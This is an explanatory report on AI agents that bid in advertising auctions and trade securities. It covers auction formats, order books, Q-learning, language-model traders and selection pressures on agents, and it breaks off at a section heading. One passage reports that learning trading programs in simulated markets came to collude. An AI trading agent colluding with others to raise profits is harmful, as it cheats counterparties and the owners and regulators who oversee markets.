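# Selection pressures on AI agents in advertising auctions and securities trading

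## How ad auctions, securities exchanges and learning agents work

Software agents place most of the bids in online advertising and many of the orders on securities exchanges. An agent is a program that chooses bids, orders or messages for an owner, the person or firm whose money it spends, without the owner approving each choice. Owners tend to keep the agents that earn more, copy them and give them more money, so over time some kinds of agent spread while others disappear. Economists, computer scientists and regulators have asked whether this selection favours agents that are fast, aggressive, self-interested or prone to collude.

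An agent learns when it changes its own bids in response to profit and loss, which can happen without its owner replacing any software. Selection occurs when an owner replaces one program with another, even if neither has learned anything. Both are separate from what a market pays for at a given moment, since a fast order may earn money today even if nobody builds faster software tomorrow.

Both markets are fairly new in their present form. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) recount in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Trading in most major asset classes is now almost entirely electronic. In advertising, *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) dates real-time bidding, the automated auction of single ad views, to 2009, when Google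 launched the first large exchange for it.

### One ad impression, from page load to payment

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. When a reader opens a news article with space for an ad, the page's code sends a request to the publisher's ad server, the software that selects the ad. Google's *Ad Tech One Sheets* describe the next steps in Google Ad Manager, which combines an ad server with an exchange. Ad Manager requests bids from buying tools, which run campaigns for many advertisers at once, and from outside exchanges, which hold their own auctions and return their highest bid. The publisher may already have run a separate auction among several exchanges ("header bidding"), and the winner of that auction enters too. Ads that the publisher has promised to show under direct contracts also compete. Ad Manager gives the best of these a temporary price, set to raise the publisher's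 revenue while still fulfilling the contract. Bidders can't see one another's bids before the auction closes. The highest bid wins, and the winning ad appears on the page.

All this usually takes a fraction of a second and happens so often that no person could approve the bids one by one. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, estimated that the *New York Times* website alone would sell over 25 million impressions a day if each page carried a single ad.

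Exchanges quote bids per thousand impressions, but most advertisers value clicks or sales, so a program has to convert those values into bids. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $2 for a click, and a prediction model estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that a particular reader will click. The impression is then worth one cent to the shop, or $10 per thousand. An autobidder is an agent that does this conversion for an advertiser, using a goal and a budget to set a bid in each auction.

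Payment then passes from the advertiser back to the publisher. Most advertisers who buy display ads through Google's own tool pay only when somebody clicks, fills out a form or buys something, but Google pays the publisher for every impression and bears the risk that nobody responds. When the advertiser uses Google's buying tools and the publisher uses both halves of Ad Manager, the publisher receives about 69 cents of each dollar spent. Google runs the auction and also supplies some of the bidders. A US judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised part of this business, but later let it keep the exchange and required it to change its conduct there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ*.

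### First-price and second-price auctions

Let the impression be worth $10 per thousand to the shoe shop and $7 per thousand to a travel agency.

In a **second-price auction** the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or a fraction more. If the shop and the agency each bid what the impression is worth to them, 10 and 7, the shop wins, pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead. If the shop raised its bid to 12, it would still pay 7, but it would lose money whenever a rival bid 11. If it lowered its bid to 6, it would lose the auction and the profit of 3. The shop can therefore bid its true value without guessing what the agency will bid. Economists call this a dominant strategy because it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do.

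In a **first-price auction**, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the agency bids 7, a bid of 10 wins but earns the shop nothing, a bid of 8 earns 2, a bid of 7.01 earns 2.99, and a bid of 6.90 loses. The best bid is just above the rival's, which the shop does not know in advance. Bidders in this format shade their bids below value, and a program that forecasts rival bids well is useful here, unlike in the second-price format.

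Ad auctions use both kinds of pricing. Google moved Ad Manager from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019 and promised to tell buyers, after each auction, the minimum bid that would have won. In its search advertising, an advertiser pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the competitor ranked immediately below, according to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*. This is similar to the second-price rule.

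### One order in a limit order book

A securities exchange has no single moment of sale. It keeps a running list, the limit order book, of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its owner will take. For one share, the book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting, earliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.03 | 1,000 (firm C) |
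| Sell | $20.02 | 300 (firm A), then 400 (firm B) |
| Buy | $20.00 | 600 (firm A) |
| Buy | $19.99 | 500 (firm B) |

The highest price that anyone offers to pay, $20.00, is the bid. The lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, $20.02, is the ask, and the two-cent gap is the spread. Firm A offers both to buy and to sell, which makes it a market maker. If it buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02, it keeps the two cents. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. For US shares priced at $1 or more, the tick is one cent, according to the law firm Katten's *SEC revises tick size access fees and round lot definition*. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a half-cent tick for some of these shares in 2024, but its latest postponement, the *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026), moved the compliance date to November 2027.

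Now a pension fund sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to $20.02. The exchange matches it by price-time priority, which fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. The fund gets 300 shares from firm A and 200 from firm B, whose remaining 200 stay in the book. Trading immediately against orders already in the book is called liquidity taking. The fund could instead have bid $20.01. No seller was offering that price yet, so the order would have waited in the book as the new best bid, ahead of firm A's. Leaving an order in the book for others to trade against is called liquidity provision. The fund would have saved a cent per share if a seller had accepted its bid, but it risked not getting the shares.

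Under time priority, arriving early is worth money. A seller who joins the queue at $20.02 behind firm B can get ahead of it only by offering to sell at $20.01, one tick lower.

Speed matters even more when a standing quote goes stale. Say the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, making the share worth $20.10. Firm B's 200 shares are still on offer at $20.02, eight cents too cheap. Firm B's agent sends a message to cancel the offer, and other firms' agents send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one must come first even if every agent saw the jump at the same instant. If a buy order comes first, firm B loses $16 and receives a notice that its cancellation came too late. The slower buyers also get failure notices. Aquilina and colleagues note that traders call this sniping, or picking off, a stale quote. Whether an agent's message arrives in time depends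 on the agent's latency, the time between an event in the market and the arrival of the agent's reaction at the exchange.

### What is inside an agent

The simplest agents react to the market using fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and they never change those rules. For example, "Quote one tick either side of the last price, and cancel everything if the index future moves by more than 0.1 per cent" is a complete trading agent.

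Other agents contain a model that engineers trained offline on records of past auctions or trades and then froze. The model's output varies with its input, such as the reader, page and hour, but the numbers inside it don't change until the engineers install a new version. In ad auctions, such a model usually estimates what an impression is worth. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, notes that these models can draw on data from many advertisers over long periods because values are fairly stable.

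An agent that learns while it trades revises its behaviour after each result. The survey gives an example for second-price auctions. An advertiser with a limited budget bids its value divided by 1 + μ, where μ starts at zero. The agent raises μ a little whenever it pays more in an auction than the average its budget allows, and lowers μ whenever it pays less, though never below zero. With a value of $10, the bid is $10 at the start, $8 once μ reaches 0.25, and $6.25 at 0.6, by which point the agent has stopped outbidding the travel agency. Real autobidders commonly combine the two designs, using a frozen model to estimate the value and a control loop like this one to adjust the multiplier.

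Bidding agents also differ in their goals. A utility maximiser seeks the largest difference between value and payment, while a value maximiser seeks the most clicks or sales within a limit on spending. Suppose each is offered one ad impression worth 10 at a price of 7 and another worth 5 at a price of 6. The utility maximiser buys only the first, because the second costs more than it is worth. A value maximiser whose owner requires only that total value cover total spending buys both, since their combined value of 15 exceeds their combined price of 13.

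The newest kind of agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Surrounding software gives the model prices, news, the owner's written instructions and perhaps a record of earlier trades, then converts its reply into an order. The model normally does not change during trading, but the record can alter its next decision, so the agent may adapt without retraining. Races to trade on a stale quote are decided in millionths of a second, far less time than the model needs to reply, so these agents are better suited to slower decisions, such as what to hold this week.

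### Q-learning, with one update worked through

Many experiments on bidding and trading agents use Q-learning, a method of trial and error in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term payoff of each action. In the version that Banchio and Skrzypacz used for auctions, the agent holds one number, Q(b), for each bid b that it could make. After each auction it revises the number for the bid it has just made:

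new Q(b) = (1 − α) × Q(b) + α × [ r + γ × max Q ]

Here r is the reward, the profit from the auction just finished. Max Q is the highest entry in the agent's current list, and estimates the profit the agent can expect from the next auction onwards if it bids as well as it knows how. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that future profit counts relative to profit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. When α is near 0 the estimate barely changes, and when it is near 1 the latest result almost replaces the old estimate.

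Suppose the shoe shop uses such an agent in a first-price auction, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent's current estimates are 28 for a bid of 5, 30 for a bid of 6 and 29.6 for a bid of 7. An estimate of 30 corresponds to an average profit of 3 per auction for ever, because 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The agent bids 6 and wins, for a profit of 10 − 6 = 4. The bracket is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 31 = 30.1. If the agent had lost, the reward would have been 0, the bracket 27 and the new estimate 29.7. A second loss in a row would have lowered the estimate to about 29.4, below the 29.6 for a bid of 7, so the agent would have started to bid 7.

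The estimates for 5 and 7 did not change because the agent tried neither bid. An agent that always picked the bid with the highest estimate might never discover that one with a low early estimate was the best. It therefore has to divide its auctions between exploitation, making the bid that looks best so far, and exploration, trying other bids to learn what they earn. A common rule is to bid at random with a small probability ε and otherwise make the bid with the highest estimate. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's main simulations, ε starts at 0.025, or one random bid in forty auctions, and falls to roughly one in 300 by the ten-thousandth auction. Their agents also start with estimates higher than any payoff they could achieve. Each bid an agent tries therefore earns less than estimated, which lowers that bid's estimate and leads the agent to try the others.

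Feedback of the kind that Google sends to buyers lets the agent revise all its estimates after a single auction. If the agent bids 6, loses, and then learns that 6.50 would have won, it can work out that 7 would have earned 3 and that 5 would have earned nothing.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. The guarantee doesn't hold when two or more agents are learning, because each agent's rewards depend on the others' behavior, which keeps changing as they learn.

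### The one-shot Nash equilibrium

To judge whether agents compete, researchers usually use the one-shot Nash equilibrium as the benchmark for competition. This is a set of actions, one for each player in a game played only once, such that no player could gain by changing only its own action. In the first-price example with bids in whole cents, bids of 7.01 from the shop and 7.00 from the agency are an equilibrium. If the shop bids less, it ties or loses, and the agency can win more often only by paying more than the impression is worth to it.

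Banchio and Skrzypacz study a simpler case, in which two bidders both value the item at 1 and may bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Suppose both bid 0.35 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.325 on average. Either could bid 0.40 instead, win every time and earn 0.60. Outbidding the other by one step is also profitable at each higher level until 0.90, where it only breaks even. The bids settle at 0.95, where a bidder who went lower would win nothing. Second-price rules lead to the same bids. Under either rule, each bidder then earns an average of 0.025 per auction. This is the competitive benchmark, and anything the agents earn above it is supra-competitive profit.

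That definition applies to a one-shot game, but bidding agents may meet thousands of times a day. When players value future profits highly enough, the repeated game has many other equilibria, including some in which both players keep their bids low.

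## The AI systems that bid for ads and trade securities

The companies that run the largest ad auctions also supply many of the agents that bid in them. Any advertiser can open an account and use one, and the companies publish adoption figures to attract more customers. Trading firms mostly write their own agents and keep them secret, so far less is public about which firms use which agents on securities exchanges.

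### Google's bidders

Advertisers on Google can still set bids by hand, but most let Google's software set at least some of them. *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, an undated Google page for advertisers, reports that more than 80 per cent of Google's advertisers use automated bidding. The share of spending could be well above or below 80 per cent, because a few large advertisers spend as much as thousands of small ones.

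Google calls its main family of autobidders Smart Bidding. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the goals advertisers usually set. The oldest is to get the most clicks from a daily budget. With a target cost per acquisition, the agent bids to get as many sales or sign-ups as it can while keeping their average cost at or below a figure the advertiser sets. With a target return on ad spend, it also accounts for the value of each sale, so a $200 pair of boots counts for more than a $20 pair of sandals.

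These targets apply to averages, so the agent, like any value maximiser, may buy some sales at a loss. If a shoe shop earns $25 on each sale before advertising costs and sets a target of $20 in advertising per sale, the agent may pay $35 for one sale because two others cost $10 and $15.

Google's newer products automate more than bidding. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser provides a budget, a goal, and some text and pictures. Google's software then decides where to show the ads, across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other Google outlets, and how much to bid each time. AI Max automates search campaigns in a similar way and can match ads to searches that the advertiser never listed. According to AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026), Performance Max grew from one million advertisers to four million in the year to April 2026, and AI Max gained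 "hundreds of thousands" in its first year.

Google told customers that, from September 2026, it would automatically move search campaigns with certain older settings to AI Max. When AdExchanger asked Brendon Kraham, a Google vice president, whether manual campaigns had a lasting place, he said the future was "definitely more automated" but that advertisers had a choice. Any adoption figure from after September will include both advertisers who chose AI Max and those Google switched to it.

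A control loop adjusts these agents' bids as they spend money, and Google also changes the software itself. *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* (2026) reports more than 20 improvements to Google's bidding strategies for those two products since 2025. One addition, Smart Bidding Exploration, lets an advertiser accept a lower return than its usual target so that the agent can bid on less obvious searches. For example, a shop that normally wants $4 of sales per advertising dollar might accept $3.60. Google reports that search campaigns with this setting reach 27 per cent more distinct customers on average. Profit may not rise, because the advertiser has accepted a lower return per dollar to reach them.

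Google also plans to change its budget pacing so that campaigns spend more on days when many people are searching and less on quiet days, within the same monthly budget. If many advertisers' agents follow the same demand forecast, they will all spend more on the same busy days. This can happen without any advertiser choosing it, because Google wrote the pacing rule for all of them.

### Meta, Amazon and Alibaba

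Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells a suite called Advantage+ that chooses the audience, the placement and the division of the budget. MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026) reports Meta's figure for the suite as an annual rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $18.75 billion a quarter. That is roughly 32 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue for the quarter, which was $59.4 billion.

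The suite's annual rate was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). Meta's ad revenue in that quarter was about $50 billion, so the suite's share was already around 30 per cent. Most of the suite's growth since then has come from growth in Meta's advertising as a whole. Meta's software can also choose bids for campaigns outside the suite, so the other 68 per cent does not all come from hand-set bids.

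By contrast, *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2025* (2025), from the advertising agency Tinuiti, found that Advantage+ shopping campaigns' share of the agency's retail clients' spending on Meta fell from 38 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 35 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third. These figures cover one agency's clients and one type of campaign, so the Advantage+ suite as a whole may still have grown. But they show that advertisers can move money away from an automated product after trying it.

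Amazon sells ads in its own shop and, through a separate buying tool, on other companies' sites and video services. For product ads in the shop, a seller can set a starting bid and let Amazon's software raise or lower it based on the estimated chance of a sale.

Engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, have published detailed accounts of bidders trained by reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. In one design, the agent observes how much budget and time remain and adjusts a multiplier on its bids several times an hour. Its reward is the value of the ads it wins. In a newer "generative" design, a model learns from records of past campaigns what successful days of bidding looked like, then generates a plan for the day ahead and sets bids to follow it. The engineers tested both kinds on Alibaba's live advertising traffic. This is good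 evidence that Alibaba has used such bidders, but it doesn't establish how many of its auctions they now handle.

### Independent buying platforms

An advertiser who wants to buy space on many websites can use a company that runs bidding software but doesn't own the main exchanges. The Trade Desk, a large American example, had revenue of $2.9 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trade Desk posts $2.9B in 2025 revenue but growth slows to 18%* (2026). Most of that revenue is fees, so advertisers spend several times that amount through its software. Meta takes in far more than even this larger sum in a single quarter.

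The Trade Desk's chief executive told investors that almost all of the company's clients were using its current system, Kokai, by February 2026. Kokai's models estimate what an impression is worth, how well it will perform and what price will win it. When The Trade Desk launched Kokai in 2023, it said the system had access to more than 13 million impressions a second and processed the information about them in a few milliseconds.

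Clients steer the bidding by choosing a goal. Kokai's Koa Optimizations component adjusts bids in real time. Buyers could once only switch it on or off, but PPC Land's *The Trade Desk's Q2 Kokai updates* describes three settings that replaced the switch. One balances results against spending the budget on schedule, another prioritizes low prices, and the third directs money to the sellers or campaigns that the buyer prefers. Two clients with the same software and budget may therefore bid quite differently, and a trait such as aggressive bidding may come from a client's choice of setting rather than from the code.

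### Language models that plan and buy campaigns

Since late 2025, ad companies have put language models on top of these bidding systems. Amazon announced Ads Agent in November 2025. An advertiser can upload a media plan, which lists where and when to spend, and the agent builds the campaigns from it. The agent also searches thousands of audience groups and recommends some, according to PPC Land's *Amazon launches AI agent for automated campaign management* (2025).

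Amazon then opened its system to other companies' models, as Despins (2026) announced in *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that lets a language model operate other software. A connected ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini agent can manage campaigns and adjust budgets, among other things (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Amazon Ads launches open beta of MCP Server*). An advertiser can therefore change the model that manages its campaigns while Amazon's auction and bidding software stay the same.

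The Trade Desk has been more cautious. In August 2026 it began a closed test of an assistant with six agents, for tasks such as building campaigns and finding faults. A person must approve each campaign before it starts, so for now the campaign builder is closer to a drafting tool than to an agent that spends money on its own. The fault-finding agent can only recommend repairs, though Digiday reports that the company plans to let it make them.

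Few figures distinguish use of these tools from interest in them. In IAB's *2026 Outlook Study* (2026), a survey by an American advertising trade body, about two-thirds of ad buyers said they were focusing on AI agents for buying in 2026. Their answers describe plans, which could range from trying one agent on one campaign to handing over a whole budget.

Language models set or revise budgets, audiences and targets. They are too slow to make individual bids, so an older kind of autobidder turns these settings into bids. If advertisers start to keep some language models and drop others, they will be judging them on this planning, and its results will depend partly on the autobidder.

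### Programs on the securities exchanges

High-frequency trading firms run the fastest agents in either market. Some of these agents are market makers, and others look for arbitrage, a chance to profit from a price difference between two places. If one exchange has a seller at $20.02 and another has a buyer at $20.05, an agent that reaches both in time earns three cents a share before fees. The firm that owns the agent usually wrote it and trades with its own money, so the agent's goal is the firm's profit, within limits on risk.

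Outsiders mostly have to infer what those programs contain. A program that reacts within millionths of a second has little time to calculate, so the fastest path is more likely to use simple rules and small frozen models than large ones. Larger models can run alongside and update the settings more slowly. Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, notes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that high-frequency traders need algorithms to compete, but that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Goldstein therefore studies trading programs that learn in simulated markets, where they have come to collude.

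Goldstein calls the deployment of reinforcement-learning traders "likely", which is a forecast. There is firmer evidence for execution, the job of carrying out a large order that someone else has already decided on. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares. If it offered them all at once, the price would fall before it had sold many, so an execution algorithm divides the order into small pieces. One common kind times its sales to match the market's usual volume through the day. If a tenth of the day's trading normally takes place in the first half hour, the algorithm sells about 20,000 shares in that time. The fund then compares its average price with the market's average for the day.

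Order execution suits reinforcement learning because it has a clear goal and a measurable result after every order. Royal Bank of Canada launched an execution service called Aiden in 2020 and described it as using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Aiden works on clients' orders, whereas the agents in Goldstein's simulations speculate for their own profit. Aiden is therefore evidence that banks use reinforcement learning, but not that speculators using it are trading against one another.

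Investment funds also use machine learning to forecast prices over minutes, days or months. A forecasting model alone is not an agent, because other software or a person has to turn its forecasts into decisions about what to buy and how much. Some funds have automated much of this process. In 2024 Bridgewater, an American hedge fund manager, opened a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions, with staff overseeing it. Funds seldom reveal their models or how often they retrain them, because rivals could use the information.

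Nasdaq, which runs one of the main US stock exchanges, put a learning system inside the exchange. The exchange offers an order that trades at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, but only after a short wait, which helps protect patient investors from faster traders. In September 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a version in which a reinforcement-learning model adjusts the length of the wait for each stock, as often as every 30 seconds. The model is designed to increase completed trades and reduce price moves against the investor just afterwards. It doesn't trade, but it is part of the trading rules, so traders' agents have to adapt to it.

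### Language-model traders at retail brokerages

Members of the public can now give a language model access to a brokerage account. Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, let technically skilled customers connect their own agents in May 2026. On September 29 it announced agents built into its app, which customers don't have to connect themselves. A customer picks a model, describes a strategy in ordinary English and puts money into a separate account, and the agent can access only that money. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

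By default, the customer approves each trade. Customers can turn this off and let the agent trade alone, but they still bear any losses, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold.

Robinhood (2026) reports that customers opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents between May and the release of the in-app version, and that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes the same figure as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 transactions per account a day. Looking up a price also counts as using a tool, so agents probably make far fewer trades. Roberts also wrote that all customers would have access that week, while Robinhood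 said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

Like Robinhood, the brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect outside agents. All of these agents are too slow to race for stale quotes.

### What the live contests found

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, is a public contest in which language models trade with real money. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each and the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances.

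| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives a slightly larger loss for OpenAI's model, 63 per cent, but likewise reports that four of the six lost money. It also reports that Grok, Gemini and OpenAI's model were more likely to bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did.

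Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. The models had to trade on a variety of signals, play defensively, respond to their competitors and borrow heavily. They lost about a third of their capital overall and made a profit in only six of the 32 results, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 performed best. ThinkAdvisor also reports that the models traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

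Two weeks is too short to rank traders with any confidence. DeepSeek was up more than $13,000 at one point in the first season but finished with a gain of $489. An owner comparing the models halfway through would have reached a very different conclusion than at the end. Grok came fifth of six in cryptocurrencies, but a version of it later did best in shares. The models are also older than those Robinhood now offers, so their losses are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

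Models given the same instructions in the contests traded in different styles and with very different results, so owners would have real differences to select on. But the contests themselves involved little selection. In the share contests, every model started each round with a fresh $10,000, regardless of how it had done in the last one. An investor who moved money from losers to winners after each round would have created selection pressure. If heavy trading caused many of the losses, that pressure would have worked against heavy trading.

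### Who supplies and replaces the agents

The table lists the main types of system. Its entries on trading firms are less certain than those on advertising because they are based more on usual industry practice than on disclosures by particular firms.

| System | Supplier | Goal | Learning while deployed | Speed | Who keeps or replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad platforms' autobidders | The company that runs the auction | Most clicks, sales or sales value within a budget or target | Adjusts bids to spending and results | Fraction of a second | The platform; advertisers can change the goal or leave |
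| Independent buying platforms | A company that bids on many exchanges | The client's campaign goal | Adjusts bids in real time | Milliseconds | The buying platform; clients can leave |
| Language-model campaign agents | An ad company or outside AI developer | The advertiser's written instructions | Usually only through stored records | Seconds or longer | The advertiser; the developer issues new versions |
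| High-frequency traders | The trading firm | The firm's profit | Rarely public | Millionths of a second | The trading firm |
| Execution algorithms | Usually a broker | A good price on a client's order | Varies; details rarely public | Milliseconds per order, often hours for the whole job | The broker; clients can choose another |
| Machine-learned forecasts | The fund, sometimes with outside data | Accurate forecasts, then profit for the risk taken | The fund retrains them; schedules are private | Minutes to months | The fund |
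| Nasdaq's adjustable order | The exchange | More completed trades, smaller price moves against the investor | Adjusts the wait to market conditions | Up to every 30 seconds | Nasdaq, under SEC oversight |
| Language-model retail traders | An AI developer, through a brokerage | The customer's written strategy | Usually only through stored records | Seconds or longer | The customer; the developer issues new versions |

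An advertiser can compare a platform's bidder with its own and keep the better one. According to Google, the British travel company loveholidays made 57 per cent more profit with Google's Smart Bidding than with its in-house system. Google chose this example to advertise its product, so the case doesn't show how often in-house systems win, but it is a clear case of an owner replacing one agent with another because of profit. After the switch, however, Google largely controls the next replacement, and it can change the bidding software for millions of customers in one update. The advertiser sees the new version's results without having chosen it over the old one.

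The platform has its own reasons for preferring one version. Google earns money when advertisers spend more and when they buy through its exchange, AdX. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that the European Commission found that Google Ads, the tool most small advertisers use, largely steered demand towards AdX. Teads, an advertising company that sued Google in August 2026, alleges that about 90 per cent of the demand from Google Ads goes only through AdX. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) also describes Project Poirot, a Google programme from 2017. Index Exchange, a rival exchange that is suing Google, says that the programme cut bids on competing exchanges by as much as 90 per cent while sending full bids to AdX. If so, the same advertisers would have appeared to bid cautiously on rival exchanges and aggressively on AdX.

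The US court ruling that let Google keep its ad exchange, AdX, takes away some of the exchange's advantages. Google may no longer give AdX the first chance to buy an impression on the open web, or let it bid after seeing the best rival offer. Google must also make AdX's bids available in real time to competing ad servers. These rules change which bids win, and therefore which versions of the bidding software look successful when Google compares them.

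A trading firm that builds its own agents pays for the software, bears the losses and keeps the profits, so it has good reason to drop an agent that loses money. Outsiders rarely see this happen, because the orders and trades they can see may look the same whether the firm replaced an agent, changed a setting or cut the agent's budget.

Execution is an exception, because the investor often chooses among several brokers' programs. Some large investors use an "algo wheel", software that distributes similar orders among brokers' algorithms, often at random. The investor compares the algorithms' costs and sends more orders to those with lower costs. This is a fairer test than most owners can run, because no algorithm gets only the easy orders.

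Retail customers have much less evidence for choosing a model, and a few weeks of profit may be luck. Price also matters. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charging for other models by how much text they process. A customer with a small account may well keep the free model even if a paid one trades slightly better, because the fees could exceed the extra profit.

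## What a selection pressure is, and when a market exerts one

Fitness is whatever measure of success determines which agents owners keep, copy or fund. Trading profit is only one possible measure. If most Robinhood customers kept the free GPT-6 Luna, for example, cheap agents would spread whether or not they traded well.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how living or artificial systems evolve, so that some traits thrive over time and others disappear. In advertising auctions and securities trading, a selection pressure makes some kinds of agent more common because owners keep, copy or fund them more than others. The paper distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. Suppose two trading firms run programs that race for the same stale quotes. Each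 program lowers the other's profit, but if neither firm edits, replaces or resizes its program, both will still be racing in the same way a year later.

Selection can also occur without competition between firms. An ad platform with no serious rival may test two versions of its bidding software on customers' campaigns and keep the one that brings in more revenue.

### Lewontin's three conditions

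The usual test for whether something can evolve by selection comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation). Those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

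Copying a file or a prompt is enough for inheritance, because Lewontin required no particular mechanism. Selection also doesn't require scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes a larger part of the total.

Copying a trading program exactly does not guarantee heredity, because Lewontin's condition concerns success, and the copy's future profits may not resemble the original's past profits. If a program won a two-week contest by luck, an owner gains nothing by making a hundred copies of it. Selection can achieve more when past results better predict future ones.

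Philosophers of biology also distinguish the replicator, the thing that gets copied, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the interactor, the thing that succeeds or fails as a whole in its environment. For a language-model trader, the replicator might be the written strategy. The interactor is the running agent, with its model, its account and its owner's risk limits. A good strategy can die out because it ran on a slow model or in a small account.

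### Four levels at which agents might evolve

**Training updates** mostly don't meet Lewontin's conditions. When the shoe shop's Q-learning agent loses two auctions and raises its bid from 6 to 7, one agent has changed, but nobody has copied or discarded any agents. Hammond and colleagues liken gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error, to the development of a single organism. They compare evolution to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who decide which models people use, copy or ban. They still call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in building today's strongest AI systems, but this uses the term more loosely than Lewontin's conditions allow. Training does meet the conditions when a developer trains many versions side by side, deletes the weak ones and continues from copies of the strong ones.

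**A firm's choice among its own algorithms** can easily meet all three conditions. A trading firm can run ten versions of a program, compare their results every evening and move money to the best by morning. The copies are exact, and the firm sees all its own results. It also chooses the measure of success, and it may keep different programs if it ranks them by profit than if it ranks them by profit relative to risk.

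When **customers choose among suppliers**, as loveholidays did when it replaced its own bidding system with Google's, selection relies on poorer information. *Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (2018) simulates an exchange that replaces unprofitable agents with new ones, drawing their settings from the survivors. The paper compares this to investors moving money out of low-return funds, but it assumes perfect information, which real investors lack. Heredity is also weaker among suppliers than in the simulation, because a supplier can update its software after a customer has chosen it.

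**Firms' growth and exit** select among whole companies, along with all the programs they run. This is usually the slowest of the four processes, and a firm's good programs can keep its bad ones running for years.

Selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a fungus in which a mutant particle spreads inside cells by suppressing normal particles, but kills any fungus that carries only mutants. Similarly, a trading program that collects small profits but risks a rare, enormous loss may outperform a firm's other programs every month, receive a growing share of the firm's capital, and then bankrupt the firm.

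### Why copying matters more than reinvestment

Suppose two kinds of trading agent reinvest everything they earn. The better agents make 2 per cent a month and the others make 1 per cent, and the better agents start with $10 million of a combined $100 million. After 60 months the better agents have 10 × 1.02⁶⁰, or about $32.8 million, and the others have 90 × 1.01⁶⁰, or about $163.5 million. The better agents have earned twice the rate of return for five years, and their share of the money has risen from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. They would need 223 months, more than 18 years, to reach half.

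Now suppose that each month the owners of 5 per cent of the money in the weaker agents move it to the better ones. The better agents then hold more than half the money in the eleventh month and about 97 per cent after five years, even though both kinds trade exactly as before. Biologists call the speed of such a shift the intensity of selection. Hammond and colleagues apply the term to how quickly users adopt or discard agents and how quickly developers replace them. A supplier that updates every customer's software at once can change the population of agents overnight.

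### Average profit and growth

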